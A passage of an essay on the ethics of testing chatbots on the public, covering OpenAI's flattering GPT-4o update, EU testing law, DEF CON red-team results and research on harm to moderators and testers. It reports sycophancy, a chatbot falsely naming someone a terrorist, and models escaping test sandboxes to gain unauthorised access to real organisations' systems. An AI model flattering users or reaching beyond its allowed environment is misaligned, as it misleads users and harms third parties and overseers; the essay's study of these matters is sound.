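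OpenAI also hadn't announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. Users didn't know there was anything to watch for or withdraw from. One poster in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, wished for a list of changes and a way to defer or decline an update. This is a modest request by research standards. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, an article about biofuels, observes that the idea of an experiment suggests that someone can stop or adjust it, or that people can withdraw.

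OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, add tests for sycophancy, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In some cases, it would let users opt in to trying a version before launch. An opt-in trial is much closer to informed consent than an unannounced update, but volunteers may be less easily swayed by flattery than the people who most need protection.

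### People who never used the system

Public release can harm people who, unlike users, never chose to open the chatbot. In 2022 a colleague of Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament then working at Stanford University, asked Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 who was a terrorist. It named Schaake, who had no connection with terrorism. Her colleague had accepted Meta's conditions, but Schaake had not, and her colleague could not consent to a false accusation on her behalf.

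Schaake found out what the bot had said, but many people in her position never will. If a landlord asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant and it invents a criminal conviction, the tenant may lose the flat without learning why. He can't give feedback on a conversation he hasn't seen, and the landlord has no reason to complain about an answer he believes. Sycophancy can hurt third parties too. When a chatbot assures an angry man that he is right, his wife or his manager may suffer for it.

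No developer could ask permission from everyone its chatbot might mention. Newspapers don't ask permission either, but they are supposed to check what they print about people and may have to pay damages when they get it wrong. Third parties have a stronger claim than users to this kind of protection, because they didn't choose the risk, often don't use the service, and can't avoid the risk by closing the chatbot.

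In one area, the law does make the third party's consent decisive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, prohibits AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2, 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose, and others if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider can't defend itself by saying that the user accepted its terms, because the consent must come from the person depicted.

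This ban does not help someone whom a chatbot calls a terrorist. She has to rely on other laws, such as those on defamation, which usually help only after the damage is done.

### What the law requires of real-world tests

The EU's AI Act comes closest to applying research ethics to AI testing. Under Article 60, a developer may test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before putting it on the market. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and policing. The developer must get a national authority to approve its test plan, although in most cases the authority's silence for 30 days counts as approval. A test may last up to six months and can be extended by another six. Any ethical review that other laws require still applies.

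Article 61 requires developers to obtain subjects' freely given informed consent before a test. Developers must first explain clearly and concisely the test's nature, its aims and any inconvenience it may cause. Under Article 60, subjects can later withdraw without giving a reason and ask for their personal data to be deleted immediately. Authorities can carry out unannounced inspections.

These rules resemble those of medical research, but they rarely apply to public chatbots. A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, and a company that offers one to the public, even for free, has normally put it on the market already. So a job applicant must give informed consent before taking part in a trial of software that ranks CVs, but a company can change the personality of a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people without asking for their consent. Article 61 also gives third parties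 little protection, because it defines the subjects as people who participate in the testing.

The 2026 amendment widened the range of permitted tests. Article 60 now also covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in a further group that includes vehicles and aircraft, if they adopt frameworks for those tests. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates the changes to August 2. The amendment's preamble lists changes to Article 60 and two articles on supervised test environments, but not to Article 61, so the consent requirement appears unchanged.

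In the United States, federal scrutiny has come mainly after the event. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation in the summer of 2026. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, as it confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

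The FTC can act against conduct that is unfair or deceptive to consumers. By late October it had not announced a finding that either company had broken the law. A finding of deception would bear on the information part of consent, since people can't knowingly accept risks that a company has misrepresented. It would not settle whether releasing a model is research, or whether an outside body should approve it first. Consumer law is also not an obvious remedy for a third party like Schaake, who was not Meta's customer in that conversation. The same points apply to a separate lawsuit in which several state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

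### Would research standards help?

Defenders of public release reply that companies learn something from every new product. A company that sells a new pushchair learns from the returns, but the parents who bought it aren't considered research subjects. Some philosophers also doubt that releasing a technology is, strictly speaking, an experiment. *Editors' Overview*, which introduces a collection of papers, reports that Hansson wants to separate scientific experiments from other kinds of observation. Kroes argues that the usual notion of control loses its meaning when the object of study combines technology and society.

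These doubts carry some weight against calling every release an experiment, but they don't apply to an A/B test, in which the developer decides who gets which version and compares the results, as scientists do in trials. For other releases, the label matters less than how much anyone knows about the ways the product can fail. A pushchair maker can draw on long experience of how pushchairs fail. ChatGPT, by contrast, acquired a sensitive new use when it was already on sale. OpenAI wrote after the April episode that people had started using it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

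Another reply is that ethics review would slow repairs. If OpenAI had needed a committee's permission to withdraw the flattering model, people would have had to live with it for longer. But reviewers could approve releases and leave developers free to reverse them. American research rules already let scientists change a study without waiting for approval when they need to remove an immediate hazard. The workload might also be manageable, at least for large changes, since OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

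The objection is stronger for improvements that need a new model. Suppose a new version answered suicidal users better than the current one. A 30-day wait, the time EU authorities have to respond to a testing plan, would leave people with the worse version. A committee might also have approved the April update, since it would have seen the same encouraging numbers as OpenAI. The committee's main advantage would have been that its members had nothing to gain from the launch and might have listened longer to the testers who thought something was off. This suggests reviewing only large or unusual changes, although OpenAI itself concluded that no launch is really small.

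The last reply is that withholding a model from the public doesn't protect them from it. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

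By September Anthropic had counted four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released versions. A wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, found no other cases as severe. The count excludes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4. In that case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online.

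These incidents are a good argument against simply testing in private for longer, but they don't rebut the demand for research standards, because the organisations whose computers Claude entered had not consented. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's AI Act largely exempts testing before release, except for real-world testing. That exemption makes sense when a test can affect only the people running it. A private test of a model's ability to hack may need outside review more urgently than a public demo of a chatbot that is sometimes rude.

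## Does the public find what paid testers miss?

Defenders of open testing say the public finds faults a hired team would miss. Much of the ethical argument depends on whether this is true. Van de Poel's first condition allows an experiment on the public only if there is no other reasonable way to learn. A developer that could learn the same things from a few paid specialists would have little excuse for exposing thousands of people.

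Defenders of unpaid public testing need to show that the public finds serious faults the developer didn't know about, and finds them sooner or more cheaply than other testers would. A long list of failures doesn't show this, because almost anyone can get a chatbot to make a mistake. Public testing also makes people safer only if the developer fixes the faults it finds. An ideal study would give volunteers, hired testers and automated tools the same model for the same number of hours, then count the fixed faults that only one group had found.

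ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025 meets some of these conditions, since users complained and OpenAI withdrew it. But some of the company's expert testers had already felt that something was off, so the public's advantage in this case was that OpenAI acted on what users said.

### Two thousand volunteers at DEF CON

Two non-profits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, ran the 2023 event at DEF CON with the AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The participants included 220 students and more than 60 residents of Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa. Each person had 50 minutes on one of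 156 laptops to complete as many of the 21 tasks as possible. The three highest scorers won graphics cards worth about $4,500 each.

Humane Intelligence designed the tasks with the developers, the White House and civil society groups. For example, testers tried to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong or invent a mountain range. Testers who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading.

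The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted submissions. So 15.5 percent of conversations succeeded, the same figure as in Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024), and 42.3 percent of submissions were accepted. The slides give the second rate as 45.39 percent, which doesn't match their totals. The table combines the slides' counts for eight of the tasks with success rates from ITPro Today.

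| Task | Conversations | Share of submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Get a sum wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Give a user administrator rights on a fictitious network | 1,378 | More than half |
| Invent a place | 1,069 | 61% |
| Rate one group of people as less valuable than others | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |
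| Misstate the law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat majority and minority groups inconsistently | 191 | 40% |

These figures measure how easily members of the public could bring out failures that the organisers had already thought of, not how many new ones they found. Judges could accept the same kind of mistake from hundreds of people, including mistakes in arithmetic, which chatbots were already known to make in 2023.

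Testers at the event found it much easier to get the models to make false statements than to excuse atrocities. Some failures required no ill intent. When one tester asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe.

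Using volunteers did not save much in wages. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic's account of its early exercise with crowdworkers, reports that the company paid most of them between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. At those rates, all the conversations at DEF CON would have cost roughly $26,000 to $33,000. Eight AI developers could easily have afforded that, and the organisers had their own expenses for travel, equipment and judging. The DEF CON crowd included skilled hackers, though, whose time would have cost more.

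### What happened to the findings

The organisers planned to publish a full report in February 2024 and released it that April. Its authors came from Humane Intelligence, the AI Village, Google and Cohere. They also released the conversations as a "semi-public" dataset, but without labels showing which company's model had produced each answer. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the report's summary, explains that some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, and others systems with extra layers of protection.

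The missing labels make it hard for outsiders to tell whether any company fixed any flaws. The organisers' initial results include the number of accepted submissions but not the number of fixes. Fortune (2023) warned during the event that fixing the flaws would take time and millions of dollars.

One published finding was that models tended to agree with users who sounded sure of themselves, even when those users were wrong. The report warned that innocent people might lead a chatbot into telling them what they wanted to hear. About a year after the report came out, OpenAI, whose model was in the event, released its flattering update. The weakness the volunteers had helped to document still reached the public, in a worse form.

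DEF CON's own yearbook for policymakers, DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers’ Almanack*, has a chapter called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", which concludes that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure." Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village and co-organised the event, argued there that the public can't properly red-team a model unless its maker's documentation explains what the model is supposed to do. Without that explanation, a tester who gets a model to do something odd can't show that the behaviour was wrong.

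### Better reports from fewer people

Cattell's group tried to solve this problem at DEF CON in August 2024. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, submitted its OLMo model with a document describing what the model was for and what its safety filter should block. Testers had to show that a statement in the document was untrue and, at first, that the failure was systematic. During the first day the organisers added $50 bounties for interesting single examples and kept the $500 bounties for systematic failures. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) called the event "less flashy and more procedural" than the first.

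*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the organisers' account of the results. In two days, 495 people prepared 200 reports. Reviewers sent most of them back at the first stage because the flaw seemed insignificant. The most common fault was that the tester had only given an example of a well-known failure. According to the paper, the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The almanack gives the total as $7,850, shared among 48 people, so about nine in ten participants earned nothing.

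But Cattell thought that some participants had written better tests for security topics than those that already existed. The top earner, a security engineer who had never heard of model evaluation, began with isolated examples, argued with the reviewers, and learned to demonstrate more general failures. While processing the reports, the reviewers also found the kind of specific, repairable fault that a public test ought to find: the organisers had connected the safety filter to the model more permissively than they intended.

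Unpaid testers can still be expensive to use, because staff have to support them and review their reports. At the event, McGregor and colleagues had to run what amounted to a help desk for testers, and they compare judging each report to a small peer review. Machine-written reports would add to this work. A developer may spend more on staff time for five hundred volunteers who mostly report known problems than for ten specialists who mostly report new ones.

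Later organisers have used open events to find such specialists. Kennedy and colleagues drew the testers for their October 2024 exercise from the top scorers in an open national round. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 people at that exercise found, in two days, 139 new ways to make AI systems fail. If the count is right, this is one of the better results for testers recruited from the public. But a participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the US government never published the report, so other developers couldn't learn from it.

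Prize contests can produce far more failures. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute in which participants attacked 22 models 1.8 million times and succeeded 62,000 times. The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 for each success. The organisers specified the 44 harmful behaviours in advance, so this contest too measured how well models resisted known dangers. Many of the successes presumably repeated one another.

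### Why a large crowd can search a small area

Adding people does not necessarily widen the search. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 review by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, compared six exercises, including DEF CON 2023 and tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. Crowds with little time concentrated on easily elicited risks and may have left more complex ones completely untested. Teams of selected experts had more time and studied their subjects in more detail.

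The review asks whether red-teaming is "security theater", meaning a show of precautions that reassures people without making them safer. The authors accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but they object to presenting it as a solution to every risk when there is no agreement on what a test should cover or what a developer must do with the results. Examples of the harmful behaviour were public in only three of the six cases. However, the authors worked from public documents, so they could not judge any fixes that companies had not disclosed.

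The DEF CON figures support the point about easy targets. Testers held 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number and only 191 about inconsistent treatment of different groups, although the success rate for submissions on the second task was close to the average. They may have avoided that task because getting answers about two groups and showing the difference between them took more work. Points don't seem to have affected their choices much. WRVO (2023) reported that bias against a group earned 50 points and political misinformation 20, yet each of the two main bias tasks attracted about as many conversations as political misinformation did.

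*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) directly compares what testers look for with what bothers ordinary users. It sorts conversations from DEF CON, from Anthropic's crowdworkers and from the study's own paid testers into 20 themes, along with conversations that users of a real chatbot had flagged because it behaved badly.

Advice and recommendations made up 30 percent of the conversations that users flagged, but 0.4 percent of the DEF CON sample, 0.5 percent of Anthropic's and 1.3 percent of the STAR team's. Users also flagged many conversations about software, which hardly any of the testers touched. Some of these complaints were surely about unhelpful answers rather than harmful ones, and the samples came from different systems. Even so, the DEF CON volunteers and the paid testers both largely missed the two subjects that users flagged most often. Across all 20 themes, the DEF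 CON conversations overlapped somewhat more with the users' complaints than with either set of paid tests. But a list of tasks can still steer members of the public away from what they complain about at home.

A developer can also pay its staff to imitate the public. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team describes playing harmless users as well as criminals. That should help, but a specialist still has to guess what a typical user would ask.

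### How instructions affect results

Feffer and several other colleagues returned to this problem in their 2026 study of instructions. They wanted to know whether red-teaming shows something like the "framing effect", psychologists' term for people responding differently to the same problem when it is worded differently.

The study used instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set in nine versions. Each version asked for physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at one of three levels of detail, from naming the broad category to naming one specific harm within it. An AI attacker followed each of the 45 resulting sets 100 times against each of five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the 20,812 usable results.

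Attempts succeeded 18.3 percent of the time with broad instructions, 16.1 percent with moderately detailed ones, and 17.3 percent with the most specific. More detail reduced success on the subjects of autonomy and physical harm, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions worked best, at 22.7 percent. Attempts succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. Instructions that defined harm worked slightly worse than those that didn't.

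The researchers also found that changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under test, at 1.31. They conclude that when testers find few harms of some kind, the reason may be their instructions rather than the model.

That conclusion is sensible, but the experiment supports only part of it. A model may be better protected against some harms than others, so it's no surprise that asking for a different harm changes the success rate. The effects of wording are more interesting but mostly smaller. The effects of examples and definitions are also uncertain, because they come from comparing only five original sets of instructions, which differed in other ways too. The testers were also all machines, whereas a bored or curious person might ignore the instructions, as many BlenderBot users did, and find something nobody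 had asked for.

The most important implication for public testing is that two thousand people following the same list don't conduct two thousand independent searches. If the list leaves out flattery, for example, most of them will never look for it.

### Do people notice more when they are the target?

Outside testers could help find insults and stereotypes that a developer's staff may not recognise. Weidinger and colleagues studied this with 225 testers, who held 8,360 conversations with a Google model. Some testers were asked to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and people outside it carried out the rest. Other participants then judged the results.

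The judges usually belonged to the group under attack, but the researchers also collected judgements from outsiders for comparison. Members of the group were more sensitive to harm than outsiders. Most conversations were judged only by members or only by outsiders, and 17 percent were judged by both. When two judges disagreed sharply, a third read their reasons before giving a verdict.

People who are more sensitive to harm are not necessarily more accurate judges of it. If a Black woman calls an answer demeaning and a white man finds it harmless, no neutral measurement can settle who is right. Weidinger and colleagues treat her experience as a form of expertise, and argue that the people a remark targets have a better claim to judge it. Members of any group will disagree about what is insulting, which is a reason to ask several of them rather than only outsiders.

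Graduates of low-status Korean universities showed in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* that this kind of knowledge helps people design tests as well as judge answers. But none of this supports leaving testers unpaid. Weidinger and colleagues recruited a varied group and paid everyone at rates based on the local living wage. Developers that complain their staff are too alike can do the same. Outside specialists under contract have also found surprising faults, such as GPT-4o's tendency to imitate a user's voice, and Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI recruits such specialists partly to discover new risks.

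### Can machines do it instead?

By late 2026, most published red-teaming methods used machines, including all but 38 of those that Feffer and colleagues reviewed for their study of instructions. This count covers only research, so it doesn't show how many human testers companies still use. But the study does show how much of the job machines can do, since AI models rewrote the instructions, made the attacks and graded the answers. When the researchers replaced their small attacking model with a more advanced one, the attacks succeeded more often.

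Companies and governments continued to use human testers in 2026. Gray Swan was still offering them prizes that October. IMDA, the Singapore government's media and technology agency, held its second national exercise that year, bringing together more than 80 experts to look for data leaks in AI applications.

Researchers often say that automated testers lack imagination. Lee and Kahng (2026) repeat the point in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, and the Korean study cites earlier research in which human teams were better at finding stereotypes that depend on context. One reason, according to the 2024 review by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, is that some automated methods recognised offensive answers by comparing them with old collections of them, so they missed anything the collections lacked. These criticisms mostly concern earlier systems, and the models of late 2026 are far more inventive, so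 it would be unwise to justify exposing volunteers to harm by assuming that machines can't produce new attacks.

Automated testing still relies on a machine to judge whether an answer is harmful. In the study of instructions, Gemini applied one scoring guide to everything. If people inside and outside a group judge the same remark differently, a single automated judge has to follow somebody's standard, and users may not know whose. The five practitioners whom Lee and Kahng interviewed also said that colleagues, testers and early users kept running into cases nobody had anticipated when designing the product. An automated tester could have tried those cases too, if it had generated them or someone had suggested them.

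The case for exposing people therefore depends on the harm. Suppose a developer already knows that its model sometimes excuses forced child labour. It needs to learn how often this happens, in which languages, and whether a fix has worked. Machines can run these repetitive tests, and paid staff can check a sample. At DEF CON, volunteers held 529 conversations trying to get models to excuse such abuses. An organiser who set the same task in late 2026 ought to explain what volunteers would add.

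People are harder to replace with machines when the harm is difficult to recognise. Machines and most programmers may miss the harm in a joke about a regional accent, but someone who has lived with that joke can explain what is wrong with it. Even so, a developer can use machines to collect the doubtful answers and pay a few people from the region to judge them. This exposes far fewer people to the material, all of whom have agreed to see it.

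Automated testing by developers also leaves a gap in public oversight, because only the developer receives the results. Journalists and independent researchers still need access to the system, though they can also use automated tools and needn't read every disturbing answer themselves.

The best argument for open testing concerns the faults nobody has thought to look for. The themes that users flagged in the STAR comparison suggest that people notice these faults while using a chatbot for their own purposes. A developer can learn a great deal by reading and acting on these users' complaints, without asking them to spend their free time getting a model to produce abuse.

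## How much harm does exposure do, and what reduces it?

Most of the figures on how much abusive material harms the people who see it come from content moderators.

### How many moderators become ill?

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day sorting potentially distressing material, and about two-thirds dealt with material involving the physical or sexual abuse of children. On separate standard questionnaires, 25.9 percent scored high enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5 percent high enough to suggest depression. Estimates for the general population range from 0.2 to 8.4 percent for PTSD over a year, and from 2.2 to 10.4 percent for depression.

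The researchers also studied 19 moderators and 26 other workers in the Seattle area. The other workers labelled data or gave technical support and did not expect to see anything distressing in their jobs. They were similar to the moderators in age, education and income. Five of the moderators, or 26.3 percent, scored above the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD, almost the same share as in the international survey.

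Trained interviewers supervised by licensed psychologists then assessed all 45 people. They diagnosed current PTSD in one moderator and none of the comparison workers.

The questionnaire and the interviews probably disagree because a questionnaire adds up symptoms, while an interviewer can ask what caused them. Someone may sleep badly and avoid company because of what she saw at work, or because she is getting divorced. About 15 percent of the comparison workers also passed the questionnaire's PTSD threshold, although the interviewers found that none had the disorder.

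Nineteen people are also too few to give a precise rate. One case in 19 is compatible with a true rate from well under 1 percent to about 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. So we can say that about a quarter of these moderators reported symptoms serious enough to need checking, but not that a quarter of them had PTSD.

The interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe on average than the comparison workers', but the scoring method makes this difference less impressive. They rated symptoms only for people who had experienced something that could count as a trauma. All 19 moderators qualified because of what they saw at work, but only one comparison worker did, so the other 25 apparently scored zero automatically. The moderators' average was also low, at below 6 on a scale that runs to 80.

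The evidence on depression is stronger. Interviewers diagnosed a current mood disorder in three of the 19 moderators and in none of the 26 technical support workers in the comparison group. Eleven moderators had ever had major depression, compared with seven comparison workers. Nobody assessed the moderators before they started the job, so some of those episodes may have come earlier. Three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly in depression. The comparison workers were more likely than the moderators to drink hazardously.

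Gauthier and colleagues conclude that moderation may put some workers at greater risk of mental illness, but they do not claim that moderation causes it. They think red-teaming could also increase the risk if organisers copy the conditions of moderation. Microsoft funded the research but, according to the researchers, had no part in its design or analysis.

### Does more exposure do more harm?

The risk to casual users depends largely on whether harm rises with the amount of exposure. If it does, figures for people who see hundreds of nasty messages a day overstate the risk to someone who sees one a month.

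Gauthier and colleagues found that hours of exposure did not reliably predict symptoms. Moderators had more symptoms if they were under stress, often had thoughts such as "I'm a loser", or coped by avoiding their problems, for example by drinking. Those who thought their employer cared little about wellness were more depressed. The researchers concluded that the risk depends not on "dose" alone but also on the workplace and how moderators cope.

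Spence and DeMarco (2025) reached a different result in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, a survey of 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. They found that 24.4 percent had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 34.6 percent in Spence's earlier online survey. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher for distress, on a 40-point scale, than those who saw it weekly or monthly, a substantial gap given the average score of 10.7. Daily exposure was also associated with more secondary trauma.

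The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. Most of the moderators Gauthier's team studied spent about four hours or less a day on distressing material, perhaps because their employers set limits. Comparing people who do this for two hours a day with people who do it for four gives little evidence about how daily exposure differs from monthly exposure. Gauthier's team acknowledges this and suggests that a stronger relationship could appear at longer hours.

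Distress did not rise steadily with exposure in Spence and DeMarco's figures either. Moderators who saw distressing content weekly or monthly had almost the same scores as those who saw it less often, about 0.2 points apart. Only those who saw it daily were more distressed. This is mildly reassuring for people who occasionally come across an ugly answer.

But the survey asked moderators how often they saw content they found distressing. Someone who is already depressed may be upset by more of what she sees, so she may report more exposure. The daily group's distress could therefore have influenced its answers as well as resulted from its work. A count of the items each person had reviewed would have avoided this problem.

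Poor workplace culture was associated with depression but not with PTSD symptoms, and no measure of working conditions predicted symptoms three months later. Negative thoughts were the best predictor, but repeatedly thinking "I am a loser" is already a sign of depression. An employer would therefore be wrong to conclude from these results that its moderators need a better attitude rather than less exposure to harmful material.

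Both studies suggest that conditions other than the content affect people. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, 89 moderators had moved from customer support, where they answered players' questions about accounts and games, to reviewing hate speech and sexual abuse. Half of them said that their wellbeing had improved. The researchers suggest that the moderators' tailored wellbeing service may explain this.

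### Forty-five minutes of insults

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* gives more direct evidence about testers. Its 20 participants were current or former students of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom other Koreans often regard as less able. Each spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to produce stereotypes about people like them, and received $38 for a session of two hours or more.

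Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the task. Distress rose with an effect size (d) of about 1.1, which here means the average rise was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about six in seven people would have felt worse. This d measures how consistently distress rose rather than by how many points, so a small rise that nearly everyone shared could produce the same figure.

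Negative moods increased by a similar amount. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma against their group and thought less of its standing. Their individual self-esteem hardly changed.

Five of the 20 participants reacted in ways that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and found herself accepting the insults instead of disputing them. Others felt hurt, ashamed or drained, or began to fear for their future. Even a participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed, because he had kept describing himself as inferior to get the chatbot to agree.

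One woman found an insult from an AI more hurtful than one from a single stranger, which she could have dismissed more easily. She explained that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because it has learned from so many people.

Yet most participants viewed the session positively and were keen to take part again. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short. Several were proud of getting past the chatbot's safeguards, and some believed they were protecting others from the same treatment. They had rarely had a safe place to talk about the prejudice against them. One participant said she felt both hurt by the answers and proud of her success.

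The researchers measured distress immediately after the task, before a breathing exercise and a debriefing, so it was probably near its peak. Nobody later reported lasting distress, but there was no long-term follow-up. There was also no comparison group, and talking to another person about discrimination for forty-five minutes might have been just as upsetting. The results do not show how more vulnerable people would react, because the researchers excluded seven applicants whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested they might be at risk.

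Anthropic's early crowdworkers were mostly positive about their tasks in a 2022 survey, a much better result than in Korea. The company had warned them about the material and encouraged them to choose subjects they could tolerate. Some of the difference is probably real, since a worker who can choose a subject such as bomb-making or insults to someone else's religion has an easier time than one who has to attack her own group.

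But the two studies also asked different questions. If the Korean researchers had asked only whether people were glad they took part, they would have reported a success and missed the rise in distress. A satisfaction survey also tends to miss people who disliked the work enough to leave. Anthropic's results are good evidence that many people can do this kind of testing without minding it, but they don't show how the rest fared.

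### Blurred pictures and imaginary glass

Facebook lets its moderators blur pictures or remove the colour, which could plausibly reduce harm, since a grey wound looks less like a wound. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026), with people recruited online for a simulated moderation job. Participants looked at 32 pictures, most of them unpleasant, and decided which broke rules modelled on Facebook's. The pictures included dead bodies, torture and cruelty to animals.

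In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 309 people to see the pictures unchanged, in greyscale or blurred. All three groups became more anxious, and their moods worsened by about the same amount. Participants then read neutral science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the pictures came to mind involuntarily. Neither blurring nor greyscale made these intrusive memories significantly less frequent, vivid or upsetting.

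Participants who saw blurred pictures reported working hard to imagine the missing details. The researchers suggest this may cancel the benefit of blurring, because someone who sees a blurred figure on the ground may imagine a corpse when the person is only asleep.

In a further experiment, 365 people chose how to see the pictures, as some real moderators can. Seventy percent chose to see them unchanged. Those who chose blur or greyscale were no better off in mood or anxiety than those who didn't. This is weaker evidence, because squeamish people may have been more likely to choose protection. Blurring could have helped them by reducing their distress to the same level as everyone else's, and the groups would still have shown no difference.

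Lewitzka and colleagues describe an earlier trial with working moderators, in which greyscale improved the moderators' positive moods over two weeks and blurring worsened them, but neither affected their negative moods. The moderators had first worked with normal pictures, so they knew what had changed and may have expected it to help. Even if greyscale works, it can't help people who test text chatbots.

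Some guides for journalists recommend imagining bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen, a technique that costs nothing and could work with text. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence of protection*, gave this instruction to about half of 202 people doing a similar simulated job and reminded them three times during the task.

On a scale from 6 to 24, average anxiety rose from 9.4 to 14.2 among people who imagined the glass and from 9.1 to 14.3 among those who didn't. Moods worsened equally in both groups, and people averaged between nine and ten intrusive memories. Those who imagined the glass found these memories somewhat less vivid, less intrusive and less unwanted, but not significantly less distressing.

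McDonough's team advises against recommending the technique because, among other concerns, it may give people a false sense of protection. That advice makes sense for an employer that might offer the technique instead of shorter hours. For someone working alone, slightly fainter memories may be worth the small effort, as long as she doesn't treat the glass as a reason to keep looking. People who thought the glass had helped them became more anxious during the task than those who didn't, though they may have been more sensitive and more eager to believe in it.

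Adding pleasant pictures to moderators' breaks seems to have backfired. McDonough and colleagues describe a 2022 trial by Cook, Cai and Wohn that used pictures such as baby animals and found more stress and emotional distress among experienced moderators. Cook and colleagues suspected compassion fatigue, a reduced ability to care that can follow long exposure to other people's suffering. On this explanation, the pictures gave moderators one more thing to respond to emotionally.

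The experiments with altered pictures and imaginary glass lasted well under an hour for most people, and the researchers measured the effects within minutes. The results show that these techniques don't prevent immediate upset, but not whether they would make a difference after a year.

### An 18-month programme without a control group

Longer studies have other problems. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tracked 311 moderators in a resilience programme over 18 months. The moderators worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing company. During paid time, coaches and mental health professionals used role play, games and other activities to teach them skills such as calming the nervous system. Attendance was between 80 and 90 percent.

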